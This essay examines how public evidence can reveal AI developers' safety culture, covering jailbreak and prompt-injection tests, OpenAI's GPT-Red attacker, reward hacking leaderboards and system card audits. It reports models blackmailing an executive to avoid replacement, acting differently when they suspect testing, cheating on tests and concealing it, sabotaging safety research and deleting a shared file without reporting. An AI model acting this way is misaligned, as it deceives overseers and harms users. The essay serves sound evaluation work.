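A test like this could miss a large improvement. Suppose one in 3,000 such attacks were a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 and one in 300,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol. That would be a hundredfold improvement, but 1,500 attacks on each model would most likely find no universal jailbreak in either. The test could also miss a small decline.

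FAR.AI first screened Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at medium reasoning, and the two older models at higher settings. More reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak, so the newer models faced a slightly harder test. The two Claude models also overlap, because Fable 5 passes some requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8.

Tests that measure how long an expert needs to get past a model's safeguards leave more room to show improvement. The British government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes the roughly 40-fold increase in this time that AISI measured in biology as progress "between model generations". But the two models are unnamed and may come from different companies.

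### OpenAI's automated attacker

OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes how the company tried to make GPT-5.6 Sol more robust to prompt injection by building a model, GPT-Red, to attack its other models. OpenAI trained GPT-Red alongside a group of defending models in simulated settings where the attacker might control an email, part of a file or a banner on a web page. GPT-Red earned a reward when it caused a genuine failure. The defenders earned one for resisting the attack and finishing their original task, so refusing to do anything would not have helped them. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find stronger attacks.

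OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks in training GPT-5.6. It had used earlier versions of the attacker in training every production model since GPT-5.3. The company reports these results:

- On its hardest test of direct prompt injection, GPT-5.6 Sol failed one sixth as often as the best production model from four months earlier.
- One class of attack that an early GPT-Red discovered succeeded more than 95 percent of the time against GPT-5.1, and less than 10 percent of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol.
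- GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 0.05 percent of GPT-Red's own direct injections.

The last figure is the least informative, because OpenAI had trained the model against the same attacker and good performance against it was to be expected. The sixfold improvement is better evidence if the test contained attacks unlike those used in training. OpenAI also reports that the model's general abilities didn't suffer and that it doesn't refuse more legitimate requests, but nobody outside the company has confirmed these results.

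Some evidence suggests that GPT-Red is a strong attacker outside its training. It succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84 percent of scenarios adapted from an earlier study, compared with 13 percent for human red-teamers. It also attacked an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office, lowering the price of an expensive item to 50 cents and cancelling another customer's order.

GPT-Red mainly improves resistance to prompt injection, whereas FAR.AI tested attacks by users themselves. The work on GPT-Red may therefore not explain why FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 Sol.

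Under the model above, GPT-Red is a clear case of a change in practice. OpenAI says it trained GPT-Red with as much computing power as some of its largest post-training runs, which turn a raw network into a finished product. It could have used that computing power to make its models more capable. But OpenAI also had a commercial reason to do this work, because customers won't let an agent read their email if a stranger's message can take control of the agent.

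### What developers do about known faults

How a developer responds to a fault it already knows about is a separate signal from its overall score. A new attack may succeed because nobody at the company had thought of it. If an old attack still works on the next model, the staff may have missed it, tried to fix it and failed, or decided to release the model anyway.

*Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) found that a publicly known bypass of DeepSeek-V3.2's safeguards still worked on its successor, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. DeepSeek's country and business model don't explain this well, because neither would have prevented the company from testing its new model against a published attack, which takes little effort.

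Other companies have responded to reports of faults. When FAR.AI told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic that their models would try to persuade people on subjects such as radicalisation, the rate fell sharply in later versions, in some cases by more than 50 percentage points, according to *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*. But Kowal and colleagues found that Google's newer models were worse again. Testers should therefore keep repeating a test after a fix, since a company can fix one model without making the check routine.

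Outside pressure can also determine how a company responds. According to F5 Labs, Amazon researchers found a way to get Claude Fable 5 to write exploit code shortly after the model's release on 9 June 2026. The US Department of Commerce then ordered Anthropic to restrict access by foreign nationals. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the model worldwide for 18 days. It brought the model back with a retrained filter that blocked the technique in more than 99 percent of cases. Anthropic fixed the fault quickly, but the government order gave it little choice about whether to act, so the episode is weaker evidence of its priorities than a voluntary withdrawal would be.

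A tester could compare developers on this signal by listing the attacks that each company demonstrably knew about before its next release and reporting what share still worked. The list should include reworded versions. Timm and colleagues adapted most of their attacks because they expected developers to have blocked the exact wording of well-known ones. If a model blocks the original attack but a close variant still works, the fix was superficial. Testers should also account for how long each company had known about a fault, since one that learned of it a week before launch had less chance to repair it than one that had known for six months.

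### Do a developer's models share a signature?

If a company's habits shape its models, one might expect those models to share traits across generations. Two studies looked for such traits and got different results.

In *The Emergence of Lab-Driven Alignment Signatures*, Bosnjakovic (2026) gave 18 models from six developers short passages with a blank to fill. Each blank had five options, graded from 1 to 5 on a trait such as overconfidence or sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. On 14 of the 18 trait scales, one end counted as a fault. Bosnjakovic ranked five developers on each of these scales and measured how well the rankings agreed using Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings.

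Kendall's W, which measures how closely the scales agreed in ranking the developers, was 0.527. This is equivalent to an average rank correlation of about 0.49 between pairs of scales. Anthropic came first or second on 13 of the 14 scales, and Meta came last on ten. On three scales of political or social outlook, which had no correct answers, W was only 0.289, a level of agreement that could arise by chance.

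The 14 scales overlap, since five concern sycophancy and two measure the same trait in opposite directions. Without the sycophancy scales and the duplicate, W is 0.46, so the overlap doesn't account for most of the agreement. The choice of models matters more. Meta's position depends heavily on one small model, Llama-3.1-8B, and without it Meta moves from fifth to third on two scales. On one scale, a larger Llama model did better than every Anthropic model. Models from the same developer varied about as much as developers did.

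The study also compared older and newer generations from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. The newer model showed less of the fault in 26 of 30 comparisons, while minor updates made no consistent difference. OpenAI's newer model improved on seven of eight scales, but Google's improved on all eight. A developer's scores might therefore also rise because of progress shared across the industry. To estimate how much of a change is due to one company, researchers should subtract the average change among its rivals over the same period.

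In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) had 25 models from seven developers play 38 games from economics. The games included the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does. A model's developer was the best predictor of how often it cooperated. Anthropic's four most capable models each cooperated between 69 and 71.5 percent of the time.

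But successive models from one developer sometimes cooperated at very different rates. Cooperation fell from 50.3 percent for OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini to 6.3 percent for GPT-5 Mini, and rose from 8.3 percent for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8 percent for Gemini 3 Flash. Size also made a difference, since OpenAI's larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4 percent of the time. If these rates reflected safety culture, the cultures of OpenAI and Google would have had to change greatly, in opposite directions, within a few model generations.

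Affonso then compared the words the models used to explain their moves. On average, models from different developers were 1.33 times as far apart as models from the same developer. Without Anthropic, the ratio fell to 1.0, so the clustering by developer came entirely from Anthropic's models. The comparison relied on word frequencies, and Anthropic's models mentioned fairness and mutual benefit two to three times as often as the others, so a shared vocabulary may explain much of the clustering.

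Such a signature doesn't by itself show a safety culture, because developers reuse data, code and training methods. A new model can resemble the old one even if most of the staff have left and the company's priorities have changed. Affonso suggests that Anthropic's practice of training models on written principles may produce its models' consistency, but acknowledges that the data can't establish the cause. Bosnjakovic likewise can't separate the effect of alignment work from that of training data, model design or system settings.

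A developer's models can also be consistently bad, as Meta's ranking suggests, and some consistent traits have little to do with safety. Cooperation in a game, for example, could be a fault in an agent that is supposed to bargain for its user. The studies would be more relevant to safety culture if they followed a company through a known change, such as a new head of safety or a decision to delay a launch, and compared its models from before and after with those of rivals without such a change. Even then, reused training data could hide the effects of the change for one or more model generations.

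## Findings of misaligned behaviour and who looks for it

Much of the public evidence of misaligned behaviour comes from developers, who study their own models and choose what to publish. Outsiders also look for such behaviour, usually by testing several companies' models in the same scenarios, which allows a rough but direct comparison of developers. A developer's own findings depend as much on how hard it searched as on how its model behaves.

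### Why counts of published findings mislead

Suppose two developers each publish every fault they find in their own model. The numbers are invented.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Faults in the model | 10 | 20 |
| Share the developer finds | 80% | 20% |
| Faults published | 8 | 4 |
| Faults still unknown | 2 | 16 |

A's model has half as many faults as B's, but anyone who counted publications would conclude that it was twice as bad. B's customers face eight times as many unnoticed faults as A's customers do.

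In practice a developer may also keep some findings to itself, so that

published findings = faults × share found × share published

If B found 40 percent of its 20 faults and published half of those, it would still report four. An outsider who sees only the four can't tell which of these happened, or whether the model had just five faults and an excellent team found four of them.

Biologists have a similar problem when they count fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them and put them back, then see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Two teams searching the same model separately could use the same arithmetic:

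estimated faults = (found by team 1 × found by team 2) / found by both

If developer A's staff find eight faults, outsiders find five, and four are on both lists, the estimated total is 8 × 5 / 4 = 10. If developer B's staff find four, outsiders find five, and only one is on both lists, the estimated total is 4 × 5 / 1 = 20. The method assumes that the teams work independently and that every fault is equally easy to find. Both teams will tend to find the conspicuous faults, so the estimate will usually be too low.

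User complaints are useful for learning what goes wrong with AI agents, but comparing agents also requires knowing how much each is used. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* lists 3,607 incidents of AI agents misbehaving, taken from public posts on sites such as GitHub and Hacker News. An AI classifier sorted them, and nobody verified them. It labelled 217 as reward hacking and rated 121 as severe, while about 41 percent did no real damage. In lists like this, a popular coding agent will have more complaints than an obscure one. An agent with 100 complaints from ten million sessions has a tenth of the complaint rate of one with ten complaints from 100,000.

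### Blackmail in a fictional company

Anthropic's agentic misalignment study of June 2025 was an early attempt to run one set of scenarios on many developers' models, 16 in all. In the best-known scenario, the model manages email at a fictional company, where messages reveal that an executive plans to replace it and is having an affair. The researchers deliberately left the model few ways other than blackmail to avoid being replaced, then counted how often it threatened to expose the affair.

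Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail in 96 percent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80 percent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 percent. Because all five companies' models scored so badly, the scenario reveals a weakness common in the industry but does little to distinguish one company's culture from another's. In a later misalignment test by Wang and colleagues, which used scenarios of the same type, results varied much more between models and differed systematically between developers.

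A model's suspicion that it is being tested can also change the result. In one variant, Claude Opus 4 first considered whether the situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1 percent of the runs where it concluded the situation was real, and in 6.5 percent of those where it concluded it was being tested. A model that is better at spotting tests could therefore look safer without being safer in use.

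The choice of scenario creates another bias. In later work on agentic misalignment, Anthropic cautioned that it had searched for interesting failures, often using scenarios with details tailored to the models it was working with. Some models might have failed less often partly because its researchers hadn't found the version of the scenario most likely to make them fail.

Suppose two models each misbehave 10 percent of the time on average across many versions of a scenario, but anywhere from 0 to 40 percent of the time on a particular version. A team that keeps adjusting the scenario until the first model fails will end up with a version on which that model misbehaves about 40 percent of the time. The second model will probably misbehave closer to 10 percent of the time on that version. The models are equally safe, but the first appears four times as bad because the team used it to develop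 the test. Since developers mostly develop tests on their own models, this bias would tend to make the company that built the test look worse than its rivals.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

Letting a rival run the tests removes some of this bias. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its internal safety tests on the other's released models, and both published the results on 27 August. OpenAI tested whether Anthropic's models resisted jailbreaks, made up facts, schemed, or put their developer's instructions ahead of a user's. Anthropic concentrated on long simulations of difficult or high-stakes situations. It said designing these simulations involves so many choices that no single team can explore all the useful ones.

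According to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*, the two companies gave each other special access with relaxed filters, so the results reflect how they had trained their models more than how the finished products behave. None of the models seemed seriously misaligned. OpenAI's o3 behaved most robustly, while its GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with drug synthesis, biological weapons and terrorism. Anthropic's models were more cautious about misuse but were often sycophantic, and sometimes confirmed a user's delusions.

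OpenAI had both the best model in the exchange and several of the more worrying ones. Scale AI's Fortress test showed the same split between o3 and GPT-4.1. All four models came from OpenAI within about a year, so the way it trained each model mattered a great deal, whatever its culture contributed.

The results on made-up facts are hard to rank because the better behaviour depends on how the model is used. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 refused up to 70 percent of questions when they were uncertain, whereas o3 and o4-mini answered more often and got more wrong. A hospital might prefer a model that refuses when uncertain, but users who can tolerate some errors might prefer one that answers more often.

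Agreeing to the exchange is some evidence about both companies' safety culture, because neither could be sure what the other would find, and managers who expected a humiliating report would have had good reason to decline. But the risk was limited. Each company was about to publish on the other, which discouraged unfair treatment, and OpenAI could point out that it had since launched GPT-5, with substantial improvements in several of the areas tested. Techzine reports that Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access soon afterwards in a dispute over its terms of use, although both companies said this was unrelated to the exchange. Such tests may be hard to repeat because they depend on goodwill between competitors.

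### Cheating in British government tests

The UK's AI Security Institute has a different reason to look for misbehaviour, which is that cheating spoils the results of its cybersecurity tests. In these tests, a model has to find and exploit security flaws in a simulated computer system to reach a hidden string of text, called a flag. Each task has clear rules and an intended solution. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models in the study used shortcuts, workarounds or actions that the rules prohibited, and that GPT-5.4's cheating rate was 14.1 percent.

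The five models were GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview, according to CyberScoop. All came from OpenAI or Anthropic, which have both worked closely with AISI. The study has no figures for Google, xAI or any other developer, so it can't show that OpenAI and Anthropic have a special problem with cheating, though a headline about "every" model can leave that impression.

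AISI also found that the models did not reliably admit to cheating when asked, and often did not mention it in their written reasoning. A developer that looked for cheating only by questioning its model or reading its reasoning would miss many cases and could publish a low figure in good faith. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that more capable models hack rewards in more sophisticated ways. If so, a developer that did not improve its monitoring could find fewer cases each year while the behaviour became more common.

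*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) is meant to make detection less dependent on judgement. It adds known loopholes to a standard set of programming and computer tasks, so that software can detect when a model uses one. This gives every model the same chance of being caught. It can't count cheating through other loopholes, so it works better for comparing models than for estimating how much they cheat overall.

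AISI reportedly also recorded 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in runs between 25 and 28 July 2026. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. If both models had the same number of runs and the actions were independent, chance would produce a split this uneven less than once in a thousand times.

But these are totals, and comparing the models requires rates. If Mythos 5 had 850 runs and Sol had 100, for instance, both would average two actions per hundred runs. The actions also may not be independent, since an agent that has found a way onto the internet might use it a dozen times in one run. Seventeen runs with one action each would be much stronger evidence of a general tendency than one run with 15 actions and two with one each. Mythos 5 also lacks the cyber filters that Anthropic puts on Fable 5, so even a true difference in rates might not apply to the version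 most customers use.

### The Frontier Hazard Tracker

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched on 1 December 2026, is a much broader attempt to test everyone's models in the same way. It has 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. Gray Swan's researchers write the tests and keep the questions private so they don't end up in training data.

The reward hacking benchmark measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It tests each of 20 models on 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, with five repeats of each variant (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). An agent counts as cheating if it tampers with the scorer or reaches the goal in a way that defeats its purpose or crosses a boundary. In one case, an agent asked to free up space in shared storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing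 a report.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | Various | 16.6–44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
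| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Each score is an average over the 25 scenarios. With one variant per scenario, a model would have 125 runs and every score would be a multiple of 0.8 percent. Several scores aren't, so some scenarios probably have more than one variant, but GPT-6.2 Astra's score must still reflect very few instances of cheating. The margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent, so the order of the leading models is uncertain, but they clearly cheated far less than Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

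Faisal reports that OpenAI and Anthropic took the first seven places. The launch announcement by Gray Swan (2026) differs slightly and gives cheating rates of 0.7 to 9.5 percent for the best group of Anthropic and OpenAI models. If one of those models did cheat in 9.5 percent of runs, Gemini 4 Neon cheated less often, and OpenAI and Anthropic are less clearly ahead of Google than Faisal suggests.

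The tracker also measures jailbreaks. A single attempt to get help with chemical weapons had a 1.4 percent chance of succeeding against GPT-6.2 Astra, 2.3 percent against GPT-6.2 Sol and 5.7 percent against Gemini 4 Neon. For biological weapons, the figures were 2.9, 3.3 and 6.2 percent. The three models rank in the same order on both jailbreak tests and on reward hacking.

Google's models resisted prompt injection best. iAfrica reports that, within 15 attacks, attackers compromised Gemini 4 Argon 2.3 percent of the time and Gemini 4 Carbon 2.5 percent of the time. Among the worst were Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, which failed 94.3 percent of the time, and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which failed 64.7 percent of the time, according to Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

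Allowing 15 attacks makes the gap look smaller than it is. If each attack had the same, independent chance of success, that chance would be

1 − (1 − rate within 15 attacks)^(1/15)

which gives about 0.16 percent for Argon and 17 percent for Nemotron. The difference is then over a hundredfold, compared with 41-fold in the published figures. Real attacks aren't independent, so this is only a rough conversion.

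Gray Swan finds many of its attacks through public competitions, in which people try to break models without knowing which ones they are attacking. This addresses the search-effort problem well, because participants can't try harder against a company they dislike. In the November 2026 competition, the share of successful attempts ranged from 0.3 percent against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4 percent against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

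Gray Swan funds its own public tests, controls what it publishes and has a written policy on conflicts of interest. But it sells private evaluations to AI developers, so some of the companies it ranks may be its customers. A paper on an earlier prompt injection competition (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) has co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, as well as the British and American government institutes. A developer that works with Gray Swan may learn about new attacks sooner and have more time to train against them.

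The results don't suggest that Gray Swan favours its partners. Nvidia helped it develop 12 of the benchmarks, yet Nvidia's model had the worst published result on prompt injection. Google had no co-author on the competition paper, but its models came first. Early access to attacks is a more plausible source of bias than lenient scoring, and outsiders can't easily check for it while the questions are private.

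### Google's best and worst scores

Google has the best published score on prompt injection and the worst on reward hacking. This seems to be a serious problem for the theory that one safety culture lies behind all of a company's results.

Part of the contrast arises because Gemini 3.8 Flash is from an earlier generation than Google's Gemini 4 models. The Gemini 4 models had excellent results on the other test, and on this one they cheated in 8.0 to 19.5 percent of runs, more often than the best performers but far less often than Gemini 3.8 Flash.

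Google's mix of a middling result and an excellent one is roughly what one should expect. If safety culture had a correlation of 0.4 with each of two scores, and nothing else connected them, the scores would correlate with each other at only 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. If each correlation were 0.2, the low end of the range that research on workplace injuries suggests for a single test, the scores would correlate at 0.04. A company's rank on prompt injection would then barely help predict its rank on reward hacking, even though the same culture affected both. Google's mixed results are therefore consistent with culture having an influence, but they undermine any attempt to infer a company's culture from one benchmark.

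The two faults also differ in their causes and in what it takes to fix them. Prompt injection comes from an outside attacker, whereas reward hacking can arise from the developer's own training. Fixing reward hacking may mean rebuilding training tasks and accepting lower results on other benchmarks for a while. A company could therefore do well on prompt injection because its customers demanded it, but badly on reward hacking because nobody outside was measuring it.

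Models from the same company again differed widely. Gemini 4 Hydrogen cheated more than twice as often as Gemini 4 Neon, although Gray Swan published its reports on the two models less than a week apart. Claude Opus 5 cheated more than three times as often as its successor, Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic may have worked on the problem between the two releases, or a change made for other reasons may have reduced it. Checking whether every model a company sells meets some minimum standard would be more informative than giving the company a single score, because a company that reserves its safety work for its flagship has chosen to give customers who use its other models less protection.

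### Telling candour from a worse model

When a developer publishes a problem with its own model, that can be a sign of a healthy safety culture, because someone had to look for the problem, report it to managers and persuade them to make it public. But a developer can also publish a long list of problems because its model has many of them.

Giving different companies' models the same independent test is the most direct way to tell whether a longer list of published faults reflects a better search or a worse model. Suppose one company publishes eight faults and its rival publishes four. If independent testers then find that the first company's model cheats in 5 percent of runs and the rival's in 10 percent, the longer list probably reflects a better search. If the rates are reversed, the first company has the worse model but still deserves some credit for being candid about it.

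Faults that outsiders find after release provide another check on a company's candour. In the invented example at the start of the section, A had two unknown faults left and B had 16. If outsiders eventually find half of these, one of A's and eight of B's, A will have been first to disclose eight of its nine known faults (89 percent) and B four of its 12 (33 percent). This share is a better guide to candour than the number of publications, provided that outsiders look equally hard at both companies. Timing matters for incidents too. Faisal recounts that Hugging Face disclosed the July attack by OpenAI's agents five days before OpenAI confirmed its involvement.

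A disclosure is also stronger evidence when it harms the developer. Anthropic's blackmail study found that the company's best model, which was on sale at the time, behaved as badly as the worst of its rivals' models. Its later research on reward hacking did it less harm. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes how Anthropic gave a model hints about cheating and trained it in real programming environments. The model learned to cheat, but it also began to deceive users and sabotage code for the safety study itself. Telling the model during training that cheating was allowed greatly reduced this wider misbehaviour, while strict warnings made it worse.

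Other developers could use that result, and Anthropic was under no obligation to share it. But the misbehaving model was an experiment, and the study also reported a remedy that Anthropic says it already uses, so a company with only a moderate commitment to safety could be happy to publish it.

Even damaging disclosures can help a developer commercially. A reputation for honesty helps to sell AI to banks and governments, and a report of a scheming model also suggests that the model is capable. Readers can partly allow for this by checking whether the company also publishes dull or unflattering faults, such as an agent that deletes the wrong file and doesn't mention it. Readers also need to know how many runs and hours of searching produced each finding, and which searches found nothing. Without this information, they can't distinguish a developer that reports no deception after ten thousand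 hours of testing from one that reports none after ten.

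## System cards as evidence

A system card is the obvious place for a developer to report how many runs produced each finding and which searches found nothing. Cards vary widely in how much of this information they include. Researchers can score cards on this reporting, but a high score may reflect careful testing, openness or just a well-staffed documentation team.

The system card grew out of the model card, a short standard description of a trained model that Google researchers proposed in 2019. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) compared five recent cards from leading developers. OpenAI's GPT-5 card had the most extensive safety tests, including attacks by several outside organisations. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 card covered reward hacking and the model's own welfare, while Google's Gemini 3 card had sections on training data and sustainability. Together, these five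 cards and 100 from the model-sharing site Hugging Face had 947 different section names, so a researcher coding the cards has to look for content and ignore the headings.

### Scoring a card

Seven items cover most of what a reader needs to judge a card's safety tests. Each item gets a score of 0, 1 or 2, much like the absent, mentioned and detailed levels that Mamirov and colleagues use.

| Item | 1 point | 2 points |
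|---|---|---|
| Tests run | Results for one or two of these: harmful requests, attacks, misaligned behaviour | Results for all three |
| Method | Outlines the tests | Gives enough detail for an outsider to repeat them |
| Number of attempts | Given for some results | Given for every main result, with a margin of error |
| Outside testers | Says that outsiders took part | Names them and reports what they found |
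| Negative results | Reports them only deep in the document | States them plainly in the summary |
| Safeguards | Lists them | Says which were on during each test |
| Date | Within 30 days after release | By the day of release |

The maximum score is 14. Two people should code each card separately, because choosing between 0 and 1 takes judgement. For example, the o3 card says that OpenAI trained the model on public data, data from partners and data from users. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gives that passage 0 for explaining how the company acquired its data, but a more lenient coder might give it 1.

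Some details would help an attacker, and a developer shouldn't lose points for leaving them out of a system card. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, suggests that the developer show such details to an independent body and publish that body's statement in the card. A coder scoring the card can then give full credit.

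The table below applies the scheme to Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The scores rely on Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a summary of a review by a Norwegian research institute. Where the summary doesn't settle a score, the table gives a range.

| Item | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tests run | 2 | Covers self-harm, prompt injection and sabotage of safety research |
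| Method | 1 | Outsiders can't reproduce several of the strongest results |
| Number of attempts | 0–2 | Not settled by the summary |
| Outside testers | 2 | Names AISI and reports its findings |
| Negative results | 1 | Reports declines in safety beneath a reassuring headline |
| Safeguards | 1–2 | Describes them, but the summary doesn't settle whether each test says which were on |
| Date | 2 | Came out with the models |

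The card's total score is between 9 and 12. The most serious negative result came from AISI, which found Mythos 5 about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research, meaning to work against attempts to test it. The card gets full marks for including outside testers' results such as this one, but loses a point for playing it down. A company that had not allowed outside testing would have had fewer bad results to report.

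Simula found similar declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5. It also reports that Anthropic's card gives more information about contamination (test questions appearing in a model's training data) than its competitors' cards do, although Anthropic has stopped publishing some of the details.

### What the audits found

The largest regular audit is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which covers cards and a company's other public documents. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Two researchers scored each indicator separately and agreed 89.4 percent of the time. The companies could then reply, which raised their scores by almost 10 points on average.

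The average score was 41, down from 58 the year before. Part of the fall may come from changes to the test, because the team wrote 55 new indicators and kept only nine unchanged. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. However, a third of the points are for information about training data, computing power and other inputs. IBM got all 34 of those points, while Anthropic and OpenAI each got three at most. The ten indicators on risks and mitigations are more relevant to safety culture.

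| Company | Risks (of 5) | Mitigations (of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 5 | 4 |
| Anthropic | 3 | 4 |
| OpenAI | 3 | 4 |
| AI21 Labs | 3 | 3 |
| Amazon | 2 | 3 |
| Google | 1 | 2 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 1 |
| Meta | 1 | 0 |
| Alibaba | 0 | 0 |
| xAI | 0 | 0 |

Only four of the 13 companies tested for risks before release and published the results with the model. Three published evidence of how well their mitigations worked.

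Some of the zeros may be the coders' mistakes. Wan and colleagues had an AI agent search for information on six of the companies. It found relevant material that the human team had missed on an average of 13 indicators per company, but it missed material on eight.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) looked much more closely at a few tests. It applied the STREAM standard to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, chosen because they were among the most detailed available. For its best-documented test, the o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, the Claude report 11 of 23 and the Gemini report 5 of 19. None of the three reports included an example question or specified what result would have proved its conclusions wrong.

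The missing details can change what a result means. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59 percent on an easier version of a virology test, in which the model picks a single correct answer. That suggests no increase in dangerous knowledge, but when the test's developers ran the version they recommend, o3 scored 44 percent and o1 scored 35. Google's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, Gemini was ahead of the experts on three of six tests and plausibly level with them on the rest.

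Audits can also disagree about a company. Mamirov and colleagues had three AI models score the public documentation of 50 models, giving safety topics the most weight. xAI scored about 80 percent, near the top, although Wan and colleagues had given it 14 out of 100. The two teams looked at different Grok models, and xAI's later card for Grok 4.1 concentrates on refusals and resistance to attack, which Mamirov and colleagues reward. Their audit found the largest gap in reporting on deceptive behaviour, where the 50 models lost 148 of a possible 200 points.

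### Cards that came late

In March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public without a card. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) on 2 April that the company had tested the model before release and that documentation was "forthcoming". Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) followed on 16 April, about three weeks after the release. It was six pages long and said a detailed technical report would follow once the 2.5 series was generally available. That report came out in late June.

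Sixty British lawmakers later signed an open letter calling the delay a breach of trust (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). Google replied that it was keeping its public commitments and that outside testers, including AISI, had examined its models. Part of the dispute was about the word "preview". The lawmakers asked Google to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, and coders should do the same so that a company can't avoid a late mark by calling a public release a preview.

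Google's later record looks better. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists the date of each card's latest update. The cards for Gemini 3 Pro (18 November 2025) and Gemini 3.8 Flash (2 September 2026) are dated the day each model launched, so both were published by launch. The card for Gemini 4 Argon is dated about two weeks after the announcement, but Google may have published an earlier version.

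OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 and said it would not publish a safety report. According to Nolan, the company's reason was that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" because o3 and o4-mini did better on many benchmarks. Those two models launched the same week with a full card. The explanation is reasonable if the only worry is new dangerous abilities, but a less capable model can still be easier to misuse, as GPT-4.1's Fortress results showed. Some safety scores became available when OpenAI added the model to ChatGPT. VentureBeat reports that it scored 0.96 on jailbreak prompts collected from people but only 0.23 on StrongReject, an academic jailbreak test. OpenAI's card for GPT-5 focused on the two main models and covered the others in an appendix.

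xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a card and published one about six weeks later. It has since published cards for Grok 4.1 and Grok 4.20, which include the sharp rise in successful prompt injections. Image tools have had less attention. In an audit of 14 image and video generators, *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (2026) found that xAI's Grok Imagine was one of several popular systems with no public card. The paper warns against reading a missing card as a sign of missing safeguards.

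### Testing, openness and staff

A full card may show that a company ran the tests, that it is willing to publish the results, or that it has people to write them up, and any of these can be true without the others.

Google's statements about Gemini 2.5 Pro describe testing whose results were not published promptly. If the statements were accurate, the late card is not evidence about whether Google tested the model, but it does suggest that Google treated publishing the results as less urgent than the launch. That priority is more relevant to safety culture, because Google had to divide its time between the launch and the paperwork. Outsiders could not check the statements until the card appeared, and even then they had to take most of the card on trust. The evidence is much better when a named outside tester confirms which tests took place and when.

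It is harder to tell whether a company is unwilling to disclose information or lacks the staff time. Wan and colleagues asked 23 companies to take part. Ten were not included in the index, and one of them said its team was too busy to prepare a report. The companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher than those that did not, which the researchers attribute partly to effort. Anthropic did not submit a report, but the researchers compiled one from its public documents, and it matched OpenAI's score on risks and mitigations. Refusing to prepare a report is therefore weak evidence of secrecy.

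Lack of staff is a much less plausible excuse for a large company than for a small one. AI21 Labs is far smaller than Google, yet it scored 66 on the index overall and did better than Google on both risks and mitigations. But AI21's model was less prominent, so the company may have had less to lose by being open. Wan and colleagues suggest that publishing risk results can expose a company to lawsuits, and a company with more users has more potential plaintiffs.

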